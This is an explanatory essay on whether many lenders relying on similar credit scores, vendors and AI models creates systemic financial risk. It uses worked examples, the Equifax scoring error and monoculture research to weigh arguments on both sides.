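# Systemic risk when many lenders rely on similar AI models for credit decisions

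## How lenders decide, and what they can share

Banks, card companies and online lenders use credit models to help choose who may borrow and on what terms. A credit model is any score, rule set or AI system used in a lending decision to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Some lenders build their own models, but many buy at least some of the components from a vendor, an outside firm that supplies data, scores, software, models or computing. The same vendor may also serve their competitors. A market in which decision-makers use the same model, or models built from the same parts, is a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). In a polyculture, decision-makers use different models with largely separate errors.

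Systemic risk is the risk that many institutions fail or withdraw together and damage the wider economy. People disagree about how much shared credit models add to it. Some regard them as a danger to the financial system, some think they add little harm, and some hold that regulation does more than any software to make lenders alike. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the lenders have in common, and at which stage of a loan.

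### One application, from file to decision

Suppose someone asks a bank for $20,000 to buy a car. The bank first buys the applicant's credit file from a credit bureau, a company that gathers records of people's debts and repayments from lenders and other firms. The file is then converted into attributes, which are single facts that a formula can use, such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. A scoring formula turns the attributes into one number. The best-known formulas in the United States come from the company FICO.

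A score ranks applicants, but to decide what to charge, the bank also needs a probability of default (PD), its estimate of the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year. Scorecards often link the two by a rule that adding a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. On a hypothetical scorecard where 20 points double the odds, a score of 660 might mean that 60 borrowers repay for every one who defaults. The PD at 660 is then 1/61, or 1.6%. At 635, the odds are about 25 to 1 and the PD is 3.8%.

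The bank compares the score or the PD with its cut-off, the level at which it stops approving applications. With a cut-off of 640, the applicant passes at 660 and fails at 635. If the applicant passes, the bank also uses the PD to set the price of the loan. A lender's expected loss over the year is the PD, times the share of the debt it would lose in a default, times the amount outstanding. If the bank would lose half of the $20,000, it expects to lose about $160 at a PD of 1.6% and about $380 at 3.8%. It can charge a higher interest rate to cover the difference, or offer a smaller loan.

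Some applications then go to a person, typically because the applicant has little credit history, the loan is large or the score is close to the cut-off. Even when software does most of the assessment, the lender may make the final decision. *Module 2*, a training guide to the main US mortgage software, makes the lender responsible for checking the borrower's documents, choosing between automated and manual assessment, and approving or declining the application.

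Validation is a lender's own test of a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, wants validation to check how well a model ranks borrowers by risk and how well it predicts the number who will default. For corporate models that span several countries, the PRA's *SS11/13* adds that banks should specify how many defaults a meaningful test needs and test predictions on more than one year of data.

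A model can rank borrowers well but be less accurate at estimating their probability of default (PD). *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a 2019 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared two machine-learning methods with logistic regression, the standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, on loans from the largest online lender of personal loans. Machine learning mostly improved the ranking of borrowers, and improved the accuracy of the PD estimates less. Lenders need little more than a good ranking to set a cut-off, but they need accurate PDs to set prices and forecast losses.

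The study also shows why lenders retrain models on newer loans. Machine learning clearly outperformed logistic regression on loans made at about the same time as those in the training data. Its advantage shrank on later loans, as the mix of borrowers and the link between their traits and default changed, and logistic regression did better on loans made long enough after the training data. Retraining helps only to a degree, because a lender must wait a year to learn which new borrowers default within a year.

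### AI that decides and AI that drafts

AI has two different roles in this process. In the first, it produces the score or the PD. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall, but that some firms used it in pre-screening, scoring, pricing and provisioning (setting money aside for expected losses). The Bank names gradient boosting, an established technique that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, between 2023 and 2024.

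The other role is clerical. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A bank can use one to summarize a company's accounts or draft the memo that goes to the loan committee. A tool used this way does not estimate PD, so it is not itself a credit model.

Banks now use AI both to assess borrowers and to do clerical work, sometimes on the same loan. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score business borrowers and write loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, seems to be used mostly for clerical work. Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, judged the lenders' examples "more practical than transformational".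 Similarly, an official whose remarks appear in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) said that most AI projects in Britain improved existing processes and did not change how firms price credit.

A bank that uses a chatbot does not necessarily rely on AI for its lending decisions. But even a tool that only drafts summaries can influence those decisions. If a loan officer reads only the AI's summary, a fact it omits can no longer affect the decision, even if the bank's rules require human review. The tool then shapes credit decisions without producing a number that anyone could validate.

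### What two lenders can have in common

Two lenders may be alike at one stage of a credit decision and different at another, and the stage where they are alike determines what can go wrong for both. An outage stops decisions, while a wrong estimate lets them continue on bad numbers. A blind spot, which is a kind of borrower or event that the data or method fails to capture, is the hardest problem to find because a test on the same data will also miss it.

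Borrower data is the most basic thing lenders share. When a credit bureau's file on a person contains a mistake, every lender that buys the file gets the mistake. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for household finance, describes a March 2022 coding error at the credit bureau Equifax that duplicated debt-collection entries in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code within weeks but was still removing duplicates that November. Such errors distort lenders' estimates for particular people. Shared data can also give lenders the same blind spots, most obviously about applicants with little or no credit history. Another can arise if the past loans on which lenders train their models all come from good years.

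A bought score can go wrong for far more people at once, and Equifax again supplies the best-documented example. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on the server that calculates scores, and test code went live. Some attributes that should have counted from the current date now counted from a fixed one. FICO's and other formulas took in the faulty attributes, and Equifax sold the resulting scores to lenders until 8 April. By Equifax's own count more than 600,000 people scored at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. On the invented scorecard above, 25 points more than double the PD. The CFPB notes that Equifax also sold some of the faulty attributes separately, so that scores which other firms calculated from them may have been wrong too. Using a different formula is no protection when the same bad input goes into it. (Equifax accepted the order without admitting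 the findings.)

It is less clear how many loan decisions changed. Equifax said, as quoted by Investanos, that only a small number of the people whose scores shifted may have received a different decision. That is plausible, because a shift changes the decision only if it moves someone's score across a cut-off, though it can raise the price of a loan for others. The dispute has still lasted for years. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) puts the number of people possibly affected at about 4 million, and the court has set the final hearing for January 2027.

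Underwriting software then combines the file, the score and the lender's rules to produce a recommendation. The leading American example is from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from the lenders who make them. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter & Desktop Originator* describes a program that assesses a loan's risk and whether Fannie Mae would be eligible to buy it. A mistaken rule in such a program would give many lenders the same wrong estimate, and they would have a strong commercial reason to follow it. The program can also stop working. IsDown's *Encompass services and partner network is experiencing issues* (2025) reproduces the incident log of ICE Mortgage Technology, whose platform many US mortgage lenders use. On 17 November 2025 the company was investigating an incident, which the log classes as minor, in which lenders had errors running both Desktop Underwriter and Loan Product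 Advisor, a similar program from Fannie Mae's competitor Freddie Mac. Lenders that had chosen different underwriting programs had the same trouble because they reached both programs through one platform.

Lenders that share no supplier can still use the same training method. Two banks may each fit a gradient-boosting model to their own customers, with the same target and one-year horizon. Judging by the Boston study, both models could lose accuracy at roughly the same time when economic conditions move away from those in the training data. Contracts and supplier lists would not reveal this shared weakness. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, makes a similar point about ready-made models in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It lists model class, structural design,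 time horizon and objective function among the features that may push institutions towards similar behaviour.

When lenders use foundation models, they share a larger component and know less about it. Few lenders could afford to train one, so their choice, according to the Financial Stability Board, is often between using someone else's and using none. If several banks use the same model to read company accounts, and it regularly misses a certain kind of liability, all of them will miss it. Outages are a separate risk that depends on where the model runs. A bank that downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its internal parameters) and runs it on its own machines can keep working when the developer's servers fail, but the model will still miss the same liabilities.

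Lenders that use the same cloud provider mostly share the risk of an outage. The Bank of England points out that even firms that build their models in-house may depend on cloud computing to develop and run them. It cites July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services around the world. A cloud failure delays loans, but it doesn't change any borrower's probability of default or the quality of decisions already made.

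Lenders that share part of their decision process can still reach different decisions. If two banks buy the same score but set cut-offs at 640 and 680, a person who scores 660 will get a loan from only one of them. But the banks still share correlated error, the tendency of different lenders' models to be wrong about the same borrowers, or in the same direction at the same time. Hedden and Raghavan observe that a market in which everyone uses the same ensemble, a single model that combines the outputs of several, is still a monoculture.

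### Refusal, mispricing and withdrawal

Critics of shared credit models often fail to distinguish three harms: all lenders might refuse the same person, misprice the same risk, or cut credit at the same time. These harms affect different people, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Systemic exclusion occurs when every lender in the market rejects the same applicant. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which counts lending among the fields where monoculture is spreading, cites Creel and Hellman's argument that such exclusion is unfair to the person even when the model is accurate overall. It can severely harm a household, but lenders lose only a little business and take on no bad loan, so their ability to withstand a recession stays about the same. The Equifax error is mostly a problem of this kind, because scores that are too low lead to refusals and more expensive loans, which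 would not cause a bank to fail.

Excluding people from credit could lead to instability indirectly, though the refusals alone would not be enough. The Bank of England raises the possibility that courts may order lenders to compensate the people they turned away. An exclusion broad enough to cover a whole region or trade would also amount to a cut in credit.

Shared mispricing is more dangerous because the lenders have already made the loans. In a scenario the Bank of England describes, many firms rely on the same open-source component or data library, which contains an unknown error. They misjudge certain risks and so lend too much, or too cheaply, in the same places. When the error comes to light, several large institutions take losses at the same time. They then lend less, or confidence fails and the trouble spreads. The Bank compares this with the 2008 crisis, which a collective mispricing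 of risk helped cause.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their overlap. If all lenders overrate one group of borrowers and underrate another by the same amount, individuals in both groups get the wrong terms everywhere, but total losses are close to the forecast. If the shared error instead makes nearly every estimated probability of default too low, all the lenders have charged and set aside too little, and they discover this in the same year.

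Lenders can all cut credit at once without any of them making an error. When a recession begins, each lender may have good reason to raise its cut-off for approving loans. Customers can go elsewhere if only one lender does this, but if all do, sound firms cannot renew their loans. Some of those firms close or dismiss staff, and more borrowers default, which gives lenders a reason to tighten again. Lending is procyclical when it expands in booms and contracts in slumps by enough to amplify them. The Bank of England defines a stable financial system as one that absorbs shocks and does not amplify them, so a system with procyclical lending does not meet that definition, even if every estimated probability of default was correct on the day the lender calculated it.

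### PDs that follow the economy and PDs that average it

How much lenders tighten credit in a slump depends partly on what their probability of default (PD) estimates are designed to measure. A point-in-time PD reflects current conditions, so it rises when the economy weakens. A through-the-cycle PD averages good and bad years, so ideally it doesn't change in a recession.

For example, a bank might have 1,000 borrowers in two grades, with 800 in grade A at a probability of default (PD) of 1% and 200 in grade B at a PD of 4%. The average PD is 1.6%. A recession then doubles the default rate to 3.2%. In a pure point-in-time system, each grade keeps its PD, but about 533 borrowers move from A to B, which raises the average PD to 3.2%, matching the default rate. In a pure through-the-cycle system, no borrowers change grade and the average PD stays at 1.6%, while actual defaults are double the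 estimate in both grades.

The PRA says most real systems fall between these two cases. Its measure of cyclicality is, in effect, the share of the change in defaults that shows up as movement between grades. That share is 100% in the point-in-time case above and zero in the through-the-cycle case. British banks that have to reconstruct missing years of mortgage defaults should assume cyclicality of no more than 30%, which in this example would raise the average PD to about 2.1%. The PRA also expects banks not to make mortgage models highly cyclical by continually readjusting the link between score and PD. The same concern seems to apply to any model that its owner keeps refitting to the latest defaults.

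The choice between point-in-time and through-the-cycle PDs also affects bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach to bank capital rules, a bank's own PD estimates help set the capital it must hold. If PDs jump in a recession, required capital jumps too, just when new capital is hardest to raise, and a bank can meet the requirement by lending less. Through-the-cycle PDs soften that effect, but the current economy still influences a bank's decisions because banks keep both kinds of estimate. Open Risk Manual's *Point-in-time versus Through-the-cycle* assigns point-in-time estimates to pricing, stress tests and IFRS 9, the accounting standard that governs provisions for loan losses, and through-the-cycle estimates to underwriting and regulatory capital. In a recession, a borrower's estimated risk can therefore rise considerably for pricing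 while staying the same for capital purposes.

Averaging over the cycle also requires data from a whole cycle. *Through-the-Cycle PD Estimation Under Incomplete Data* (2025) says it is often unrealistic to assume such data are available. A lender whose records begin after the last recession will average over only good years and underestimate PD. Competitors that bought the same short history will underestimate it too.

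## The case that shared credit models endanger the financial system

When one lender underestimates how likely its borrowers are to default, it loses money, but the damage usually doesn't spread, because its competitors are still sound and can lend to its customers. People who see shared credit models as a danger to the financial system worry that the competitors will have made the same mistake at the same time.

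Concern about lenders using similar methods predates today's AI. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed" (quoted in Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*). In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, Gensler and Bailey (2020) extended the argument to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models. They expected its broad adoption to make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected, and to open gaps in regulation. They reasoned that models built on the same datasets will tend to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep" (quoted in Vereckey, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*). As a precedent, they cited the financial industry's reliance before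 2008 on three rating agencies to judge complex bundles of debt.

Gary Gensler later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and applied the argument to home loans. In remarks reported by CFO Dive, he said that if one firm owns a really good pool of mortgage data, "everybody is going to have to go to that data aggregator".

The 2008 financial crisis supports part of this argument. A few opinions about risk from rating agencies spread through the whole system, and they were wrong in the same direction. The crisis is good evidence that shared estimates can be dangerous, but because the agencies used older methods, it is much weaker evidence that AI will make lenders share more of them.

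### Ten lenders, one mistake

Suppose ten lenders of equal size each forecast what share of their borrowers will default next year. Each lender's forecast error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each lender then has a 2.3% chance, or about one year in 44, that defaults will exceed its forecast by more than 2 points.

Now let r be the share of the error variance that all ten lenders have in common, perhaps because they bought the same score or trained their models on the same years. The rest of each lender's error is its own. Across the whole system, the lenders' own errors partly cancel, and averaging over ten lenders cuts their variance to a tenth. The common error hits everyone at once, so averaging does nothing to it. The variance of the system's error is therefore:

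r + (1 − r)/10

| Common share r | Standard deviation of the system's error | Chance that the system's defaults exceed the forecast by over 2 points | Same chance for any single lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 points | about 1 in 10 billion | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 points | about 1 in 450,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 points | 0.35% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 point | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Even with a small common share of r = 0.1, a large system-wide error is thousands of times likelier than with fully separate errors, though still rare. Adding lenders helps little, so a market with many lenders can behave like one with few. At r = 0.5, going from ten lenders to a hundred lowers the standard deviation only from 0.74 to 0.71, because the common part of the error never averages out.

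Sharing a model doesn't raise the average number of lenders in trouble. When the ten lenders' errors are separate, at least one has a year this bad about one year in five, and the others can usually step in. If the errors are fully shared, all ten have a bad year together, but only once in 44 years, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. The bell curve probably understates the danger, since shared errors are likely to be largest in recessions that the training data don't cover. The table may also overstate the danger, because it keeps each lender's error at 1 point whatever the value of r, whereas a lender would normally buy a shared model because it is more accurate. Greater accuracy can offset the risk from sharing, but the improvement would have to be large. A single model used by all ten lenders would need an error with a standard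 deviation of 0.32 points, less than a third of the original, to leave the system as safe as ten separate models do.

### Why inspecting each lender misses the danger

The last column of the table is the same in every row. A supervisor who examines the ten lenders one at a time finds the same typical error and the same 2.3% chance of a bad year, whether the lenders' mistakes are unrelated or identical. A lender validating its own model can't detect the difference either. Measuring r requires comparing errors across lenders, which the lenders have no particular reason to do.

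The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, says trouble can arise even when every firm manages its own risks well, because firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider what they do collectively. Similarly, Gensler (2023), in *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that improving the existing rules on model risk would lower risk overall, but that such rules mostly work firm by firm. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), he described the problem as "horizontal" because many institutions may rely on one base model or one data aggregator, while most regulation deals with institutions individually.

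Supervisors do have some tools that cover many banks at once, such as a matrix of which banks owe money to which. Stress tests use it to trace how one failure could cause others. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), points out that such a matrix does not capture a shared model well. Two banks that have never lent to each other can still fail together if they priced their loans with the same flawed default probabilities.

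*The Innovation Tax* (2026) calls this link "algorithmic coupling". It starts with the correlation between any two banks that comes from facing the same interest rates and economy, then adds a term for shared AI that depends on how much their vendors overlap. This is useful because it separates the correlation due to shared models from the correlation the economy would have caused anyway. But the added term is positive by definition, so it isn't evidence that shared vendors make banks' decisions more alike.

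*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) provides some experimental evidence, though its AI models act as borrowers rather than lenders. Three small language models ran the 15 borrowers in each simulated market. Over 15 rounds, the borrowers could borrow more to buy collateral, sell collateral to repay debt, or do nothing. Every borrower saw these options in the same order in 12 of the markets, while Li varied the order from borrower to borrower in 12 matching markets. The order carried no information about which option was profitable, so it should have made no difference.

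Debt grew by almost the same amount on average in both sets of markets, about 0.71 times the borrowers' initial spare borrowing capacity. But the spread between markets was twice as wide when all borrowers saw the same order. Markets where the option to borrow came first ended with 58% more debt than markets where the option to repay came first. If the order had no effect, a gap as large as the one in Li's main test would arise by chance in only 2 of 8,100 possible assignments. The table shows the same pattern, in which a shared quirk does not change the average but makes extreme outcomes more common.

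The extra debt was also riskier than its size suggests. Li applied a hypothetical fall in prices to the final accounts and found that losses were about four times as large in the markets with more debt. A loan causes a loss only when the debt exceeds what the collateral will sell for, and higher debt pushes more borrowers past that point.

The models in the experiment were small and far behind the current frontier, no market had any bad debt, and no one was estimating a probability of default. The experiment shows that a trivial shared input can move a whole credit market, but it can't be used to estimate r among real banks. It also shows how misleading a count of models can be. Li gave the three models equal numbers of borrowers, yet one model made 86% of the purchases on credit and another never traded.

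### Why lenders would converge

*The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Financial Stability Board, 2024) gives four reasons why lenders may end up relying on similar models despite the risk. Firms copy one another's choices. A vendor's model may improve as more customers use it, which attracts still more customers. Few models and datasets may be good enough to consider. And because vendors often keep their training data secret, lenders may unknowingly buy models trained on the same data.

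Cost also leads lenders to rely on the same models when those models are very large. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics who has studied AI and financial stability, expects most institutions to end up with the same few models because only a handful of firms can afford to build the best ones (Danielsson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Open-weight models give lenders more suppliers to choose from, but he thinks they do little to solve the problem because their developers train them on much the same data.

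Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that competing firms can each have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm, even though all of them would do better if none did. This can happen without a recession or other shock. Their main example is hiring, but they also name lending as an application, and the set-up carries over fairly easily.

Two lenders can each make one loan, and chance decides which picks first. Each lends to the highest applicant in its ranking who is still available, and that applicant always accepts. A lender can have its own staff rank the applicants, in which case its mistakes are independent of the other lender's, or it can buy a ranking from the only vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either lender's staff, but if both lenders buy from the vendor, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

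The theorem states that, for any level of staff accuracy, there is some higher level of algorithm accuracy at which each lender earns more by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But at that level, the two lenders together would earn more if both relied on their staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road lengthens every driver's journey because each has reason to use it.

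A small invented example shows how this can happen. Three applicants would earn a lender $2,000, $1,000 and nothing. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models for which Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result. In that model, each extra pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 0.50 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A lender's expected profit, before it knows who picks first, is:

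| | Other lender relies on staff | Other lender uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This lender relies on staff** | $1,241 | $1,229 |
| **This lender uses the algorithm** | $1,277 | $1,236 |

Each lender earns more with the algorithm whichever method the other uses, so both adopt it and earn $1,236 each. If both had relied on their staff, each would have earned $1,241.

The lender that picks second bears the loss. The lender that picks first earns about $43 more because the algorithm is more accurate. But the second lender has to take the next name on the same list, and it earns about $54 less. With its own ranking, it might have found a good applicant whom its competitor had ranked too low.

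The proof depends on two conditions. First, a second, independent ranking must be useful, meaning that when two such rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top name on a list must still be better, on average, than the second name. Second, it must be better to choose after a less accurate competitor, because that competitor leaves better applicants behind.

Under these conditions, at some level of accuracy, a lender whose competitor uses the algorithm earns the same whether it uses the algorithm or its own staff. It would earn more using staff if its competitor also used staff, so both lenders would be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each lender strictly prefers it, but both still earn less than they would if neither used it.

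The effect is often small. In the invented example, the two lenders together earn about half a percent less when they share the algorithm. This loss occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best applicant first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm makes both lenders better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three applicants, but a difference of only 0.551 against 0.552 in a case with three firms. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard way to describe noisy rankings, sharing has no effect. With some kinds of error and 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

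Real lenders also make thousands of loans and compete on price, which the theorem doesn't account for. It doesn't include bank failures or recessions either, so it doesn't show that shared models cause crises. It does help the case by explaining lenders' incentives. Each lender can test the shared model, correctly find it more accurate and buy it, and nothing in that process would reveal any harm to the group.

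Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge a separate harm to applicants whom a shared algorithm rejects everywhere, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely. The theorem shows that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily produce better decisions overall, so the harm can't be defended by assuming that society gets better decisions in return.

### How a downturn could feed on itself

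In the more alarming version of the argument, not only do lenders' errors add up, but their reactions to bad news make the news worse. A furniture maker, for example, might have a three-year loan due in June. It can easily pay the interest but, like many firms, expects to repay the loan by taking out a new one.

The shock comes in March, when export orders fall across the industry and a few firms miss payments. The lenders' models take in the same bureau data, and within weeks they all raise the furniture maker's probability of default from about 2.5% to about 5%. Each lender has a cut-off at 4%, so by April they would all reject the firm, which any of them would have approved in February, even though no manager has decided to cut lending to furniture makers.

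In June the firm can't refinance. If the lenders had used different models, their estimates might have ranged from 3% to 7%, and at least one of them would probably still have offered a loan. Without a loan, the firm defaults on the whole debt, even though it could have kept paying interest. It lays off its staff and doesn't pay its suppliers, and some of those workers and suppliers have loans too.

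The lenders then retrain their models on data that include the furniture maker's accounts and its default, but not what would have happened if someone had renewed the loan. The retrained models therefore give similar firms higher probabilities of default, more of those firms fail the cut-off, and the sequence starts again. A lender that checks its model against the outcome will find that the prediction was correct, even if the prediction helped cause the default.

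The strength of this loop depends on how many further defaults each default causes. Suppose a shock adds 1 point to the default rate, and every extra point of defaults makes lenders refuse enough refinancing to cause another k points. The total increase is 1 + k + k² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The final increase is 1.25 points if k is 0.2, 2 points if k is 0.5, and 5 points if k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, defaults keep rising until something outside the loop stops the rise, such as a central bank or a government guarantee. Shared models can raise k because a borrower whom one lender refuses is less likely to get a loan from another.

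The logic of the loop doesn't establish how large k is. Retraining is also slower than the argument sometimes implies because new defaults take a year to show up, although models that use missed payments or current account data can react much sooner. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues, in a related point, that the errors of correlated agents built on language models can compound over time when the agents keep changing a situation they all respond to. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's set-up, by contrast, each firm chooses only once.

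Bank leverage, the use of borrowed money to fund loans, strengthens the loop. Suppose a bank funds $100 of loans with $8 of its owners' money and wants to keep that ratio. If it loses $2, the remaining $6 supports only $75 of loans. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to cut its lending by far more than it lost. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that leverage does more damage when AI leads institutions to respond to a shock in similar ways, because many of them shrink at once.

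They also describe how leverage builds up before a shock. In a boom, rising asset prices increase the value of collateral, which makes borrowing easier, and the extra credit supports further growth. Credit models could add to this. If every lender's model is trained on data from years with few defaults, estimated default probabilities fall at all of them together, and applicants they would once have rejected are approved. Lenders then already hold the loans most likely to default when the shock arrives.

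Danielsson expects AI to make crises faster as well as more synchronized. When a shock hits, he argues, institutions with the same model see the same risk and act on it together, whereas people differ more, which tends to steady the system. His clearest examples come from financial markets, where everyone can try to sell in the same minute and the price falls further than the news warrants. This argument applies only partly to credit, because a bank can stop approving loans overnight but can't call in most of the mortgages it has already made.

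### Errors that stay hidden, then come out at once

Shared models can also weaken the checks that would normally catch a mistake. A bank that doubts its estimate for some group of borrowers can look at what competitors charge them, but if the competitors use the same model, their prices will seem to confirm the estimate. Danielsson calls this a shared blind spot and warns that people will treat the agreement as evidence. If one forecast has a typical error of 1 point, the average of ten forecasts with independent errors has a typical error of about 0.32 points, while the average of ten copies of the same forecast still has an error of 1 point.

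Danielsson thinks supervisors, who are supposed to notice what individual firms can't, will often have the same blind spot as the firms. Most supervisors can't build frontier models, so they must choose between running weaker models in-house and using the same vendors as the banks. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model, as the exception. If a supervisor uses the banks' model to combine their reports, it will miss anything the model fails to detect.

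He adds that trust in AI grows in normal times, when its predictions are mostly right, even though it remains poor at predicting rare and extreme events. Institutions will therefore rely on it most heavily just before it is least reliable. This seems plausible for credit models, since a lender's millions of loan records may cover only one or two recessions.

The discovery of a shared flaw can itself be a shock. Cecchetti and colleagues expect abrupt reactions once institutions recognize that their models are malfunctioning, and they cite research that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. A lender that no longer trusts its estimates of default risk doesn't know whom to approve or what to charge, so it may stop lending until it has a replacement model. If most lenders use the same model, they may all stop in the same week, possibly while the economy is doing fine.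 Banks also fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and depositors who hear that several banks have mispriced their loans may withdraw their money before they learn which banks are affected.

Cecchetti and colleagues rank model uniformity third among the 11 existing features of AI that they examine, and link it to four of their five sources of systemic risk. The ranking reflects how many kinds of risk each feature is linked to, and they say explicitly that it does not measure how severe the risks are. A shorter policy note by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues cuts the list to five features, including model uniformity, and then discusses changes in regulation.

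They also concede that much of this is familiar. Reliance on a few pre-trained AI models poses risks similar to reliance on a limited set of credit-scoring models, they write, and risk managers already learn the same theory from the same textbooks. Lenders have shared scores for decades, which makes the mechanism more believable but also means that AI may add only a little to the existing risk.

How much AI adds to the risk depends on how lenders use it. The Financial Stability Board warns that a shock could hit a group of lenders with the same models and data "as if it were a single institution", as in the bottom row of the table. But the Board expects large language models to have a minimal effect on correlations if firms use them mainly to draft documents, train staff and look things up. That expectation doesn't cover the shared scores and underwriting software that already help decide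 who gets a loan.

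## The case that shared models add little harm

Manish Raghavan helped prove that a more accurate shared algorithm can leave competing firms worse off. He has since argued with the philosopher Brian Hedden that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. Hedden and Raghavan focus mostly on hiring and extend their argument to lending in a few sentences at the end. They don't discuss bank failures or recessions, so their case bears most directly on who gets credit, and applying it to financial stability takes extra steps.

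### Exclusion when the number of places is fixed

Critics worry most about systemic exclusion, in which every firm uses the same algorithm and a person who scores badly is rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm need not leave more people out. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms. Ten people will miss out whichever algorithms the firms use. Under monoculture, they are the ten at the bottom of the shared ranking. The runner-up for one job gets the next, because that person is then at the top of the remaining list. Under polyculture, a different ten may miss out, and they could include someone whom all 90 firms ranked second, if each firm had a different first choice.

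The reply is less firm about social groups. A single algorithm is more likely to rank a whole group last than 90 separate algorithms are to all do so. But separate algorithms can leave a group without jobs even if none of them ranks its members last, so they can produce that outcome in more ways. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either arrangement could be worse for groups, depending on the biases of the available algorithms. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on a single ranking.

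Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, fewer people get jobs under monoculture than under polyculture, because polyculture gives each person several chances to clear it. They set this case aside for hiring, since it implies that using a variety of algorithms creates jobs. The case is more relevant to credit, because lenders normally use a threshold to approve loans.

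### What happens to the cut-off

The point about fixed places comes from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many firms and more applicants than places. Each applicant has a true value, but firms see only an estimate, which is that value plus a random error. Under monoculture all firms see the same estimate, while under polyculture each firm sees its own, with an independent error. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate exceeds their cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best. Cut-offs settle at the level that exactly fills the places.

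Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one lucky estimate, so more people would clear any given cut-off. Since the number of places is fixed, the cut-off has to be higher than under monoculture. Monoculture's lower cut-off is good for applicants as a whole. Everyone who gets a place under monoculture also gets their first choice, because an estimate that clears one firm's cut-off clears them all. Polyculture favours people with the time and money to apply to more firms, which doesn't help applicants under monoculture.

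Firms, however, do better under polyculture. When there are many firms, the highest of an applicant's estimates separates strong from weak applicants almost perfectly, even if each estimate is poor. In the limit, only the best applicants get places. This holds only if extreme errors are rare, as they are with a bell curve. Hedden and Raghavan note a later result by the same pair, that selection under polyculture approaches a lottery if extreme errors are common enough.

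*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds similar benefits to applicants when only a few firms compete, but adds that inequality can grow if firms' rankings agree more about one group than another. Lenders might agree more about some groups than others, since some people's credit files are much more detailed.

### Lenders' errors already overlap

Peng and Garg find that firms benefit from evaluating candidates differently from one another, but this advantage depends on the firms making independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that errors are ever independent in practice. Hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and algorithms often train on overlapping data. The realistic alternative to one shared model is therefore several models that make many of the same mistakes.

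In the ten-lender example, if half of the error variance is already common to all ten lenders, the system's error has a standard deviation of 0.74 points, against 1 point for each lender. If all ten then switch to one model, the system's error becomes that model's error. The switch therefore makes the system safer only if the new model's error has a standard deviation below 0.74 points, which is at least 26% smaller than that of the models it replaces.

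With n lenders and a common share r, the break-even reduction is 1 − √(r + (1 − r)/n). For ten lenders it falls quickly as r rises:

| Common share of error variance before the switch | Reduction in error needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

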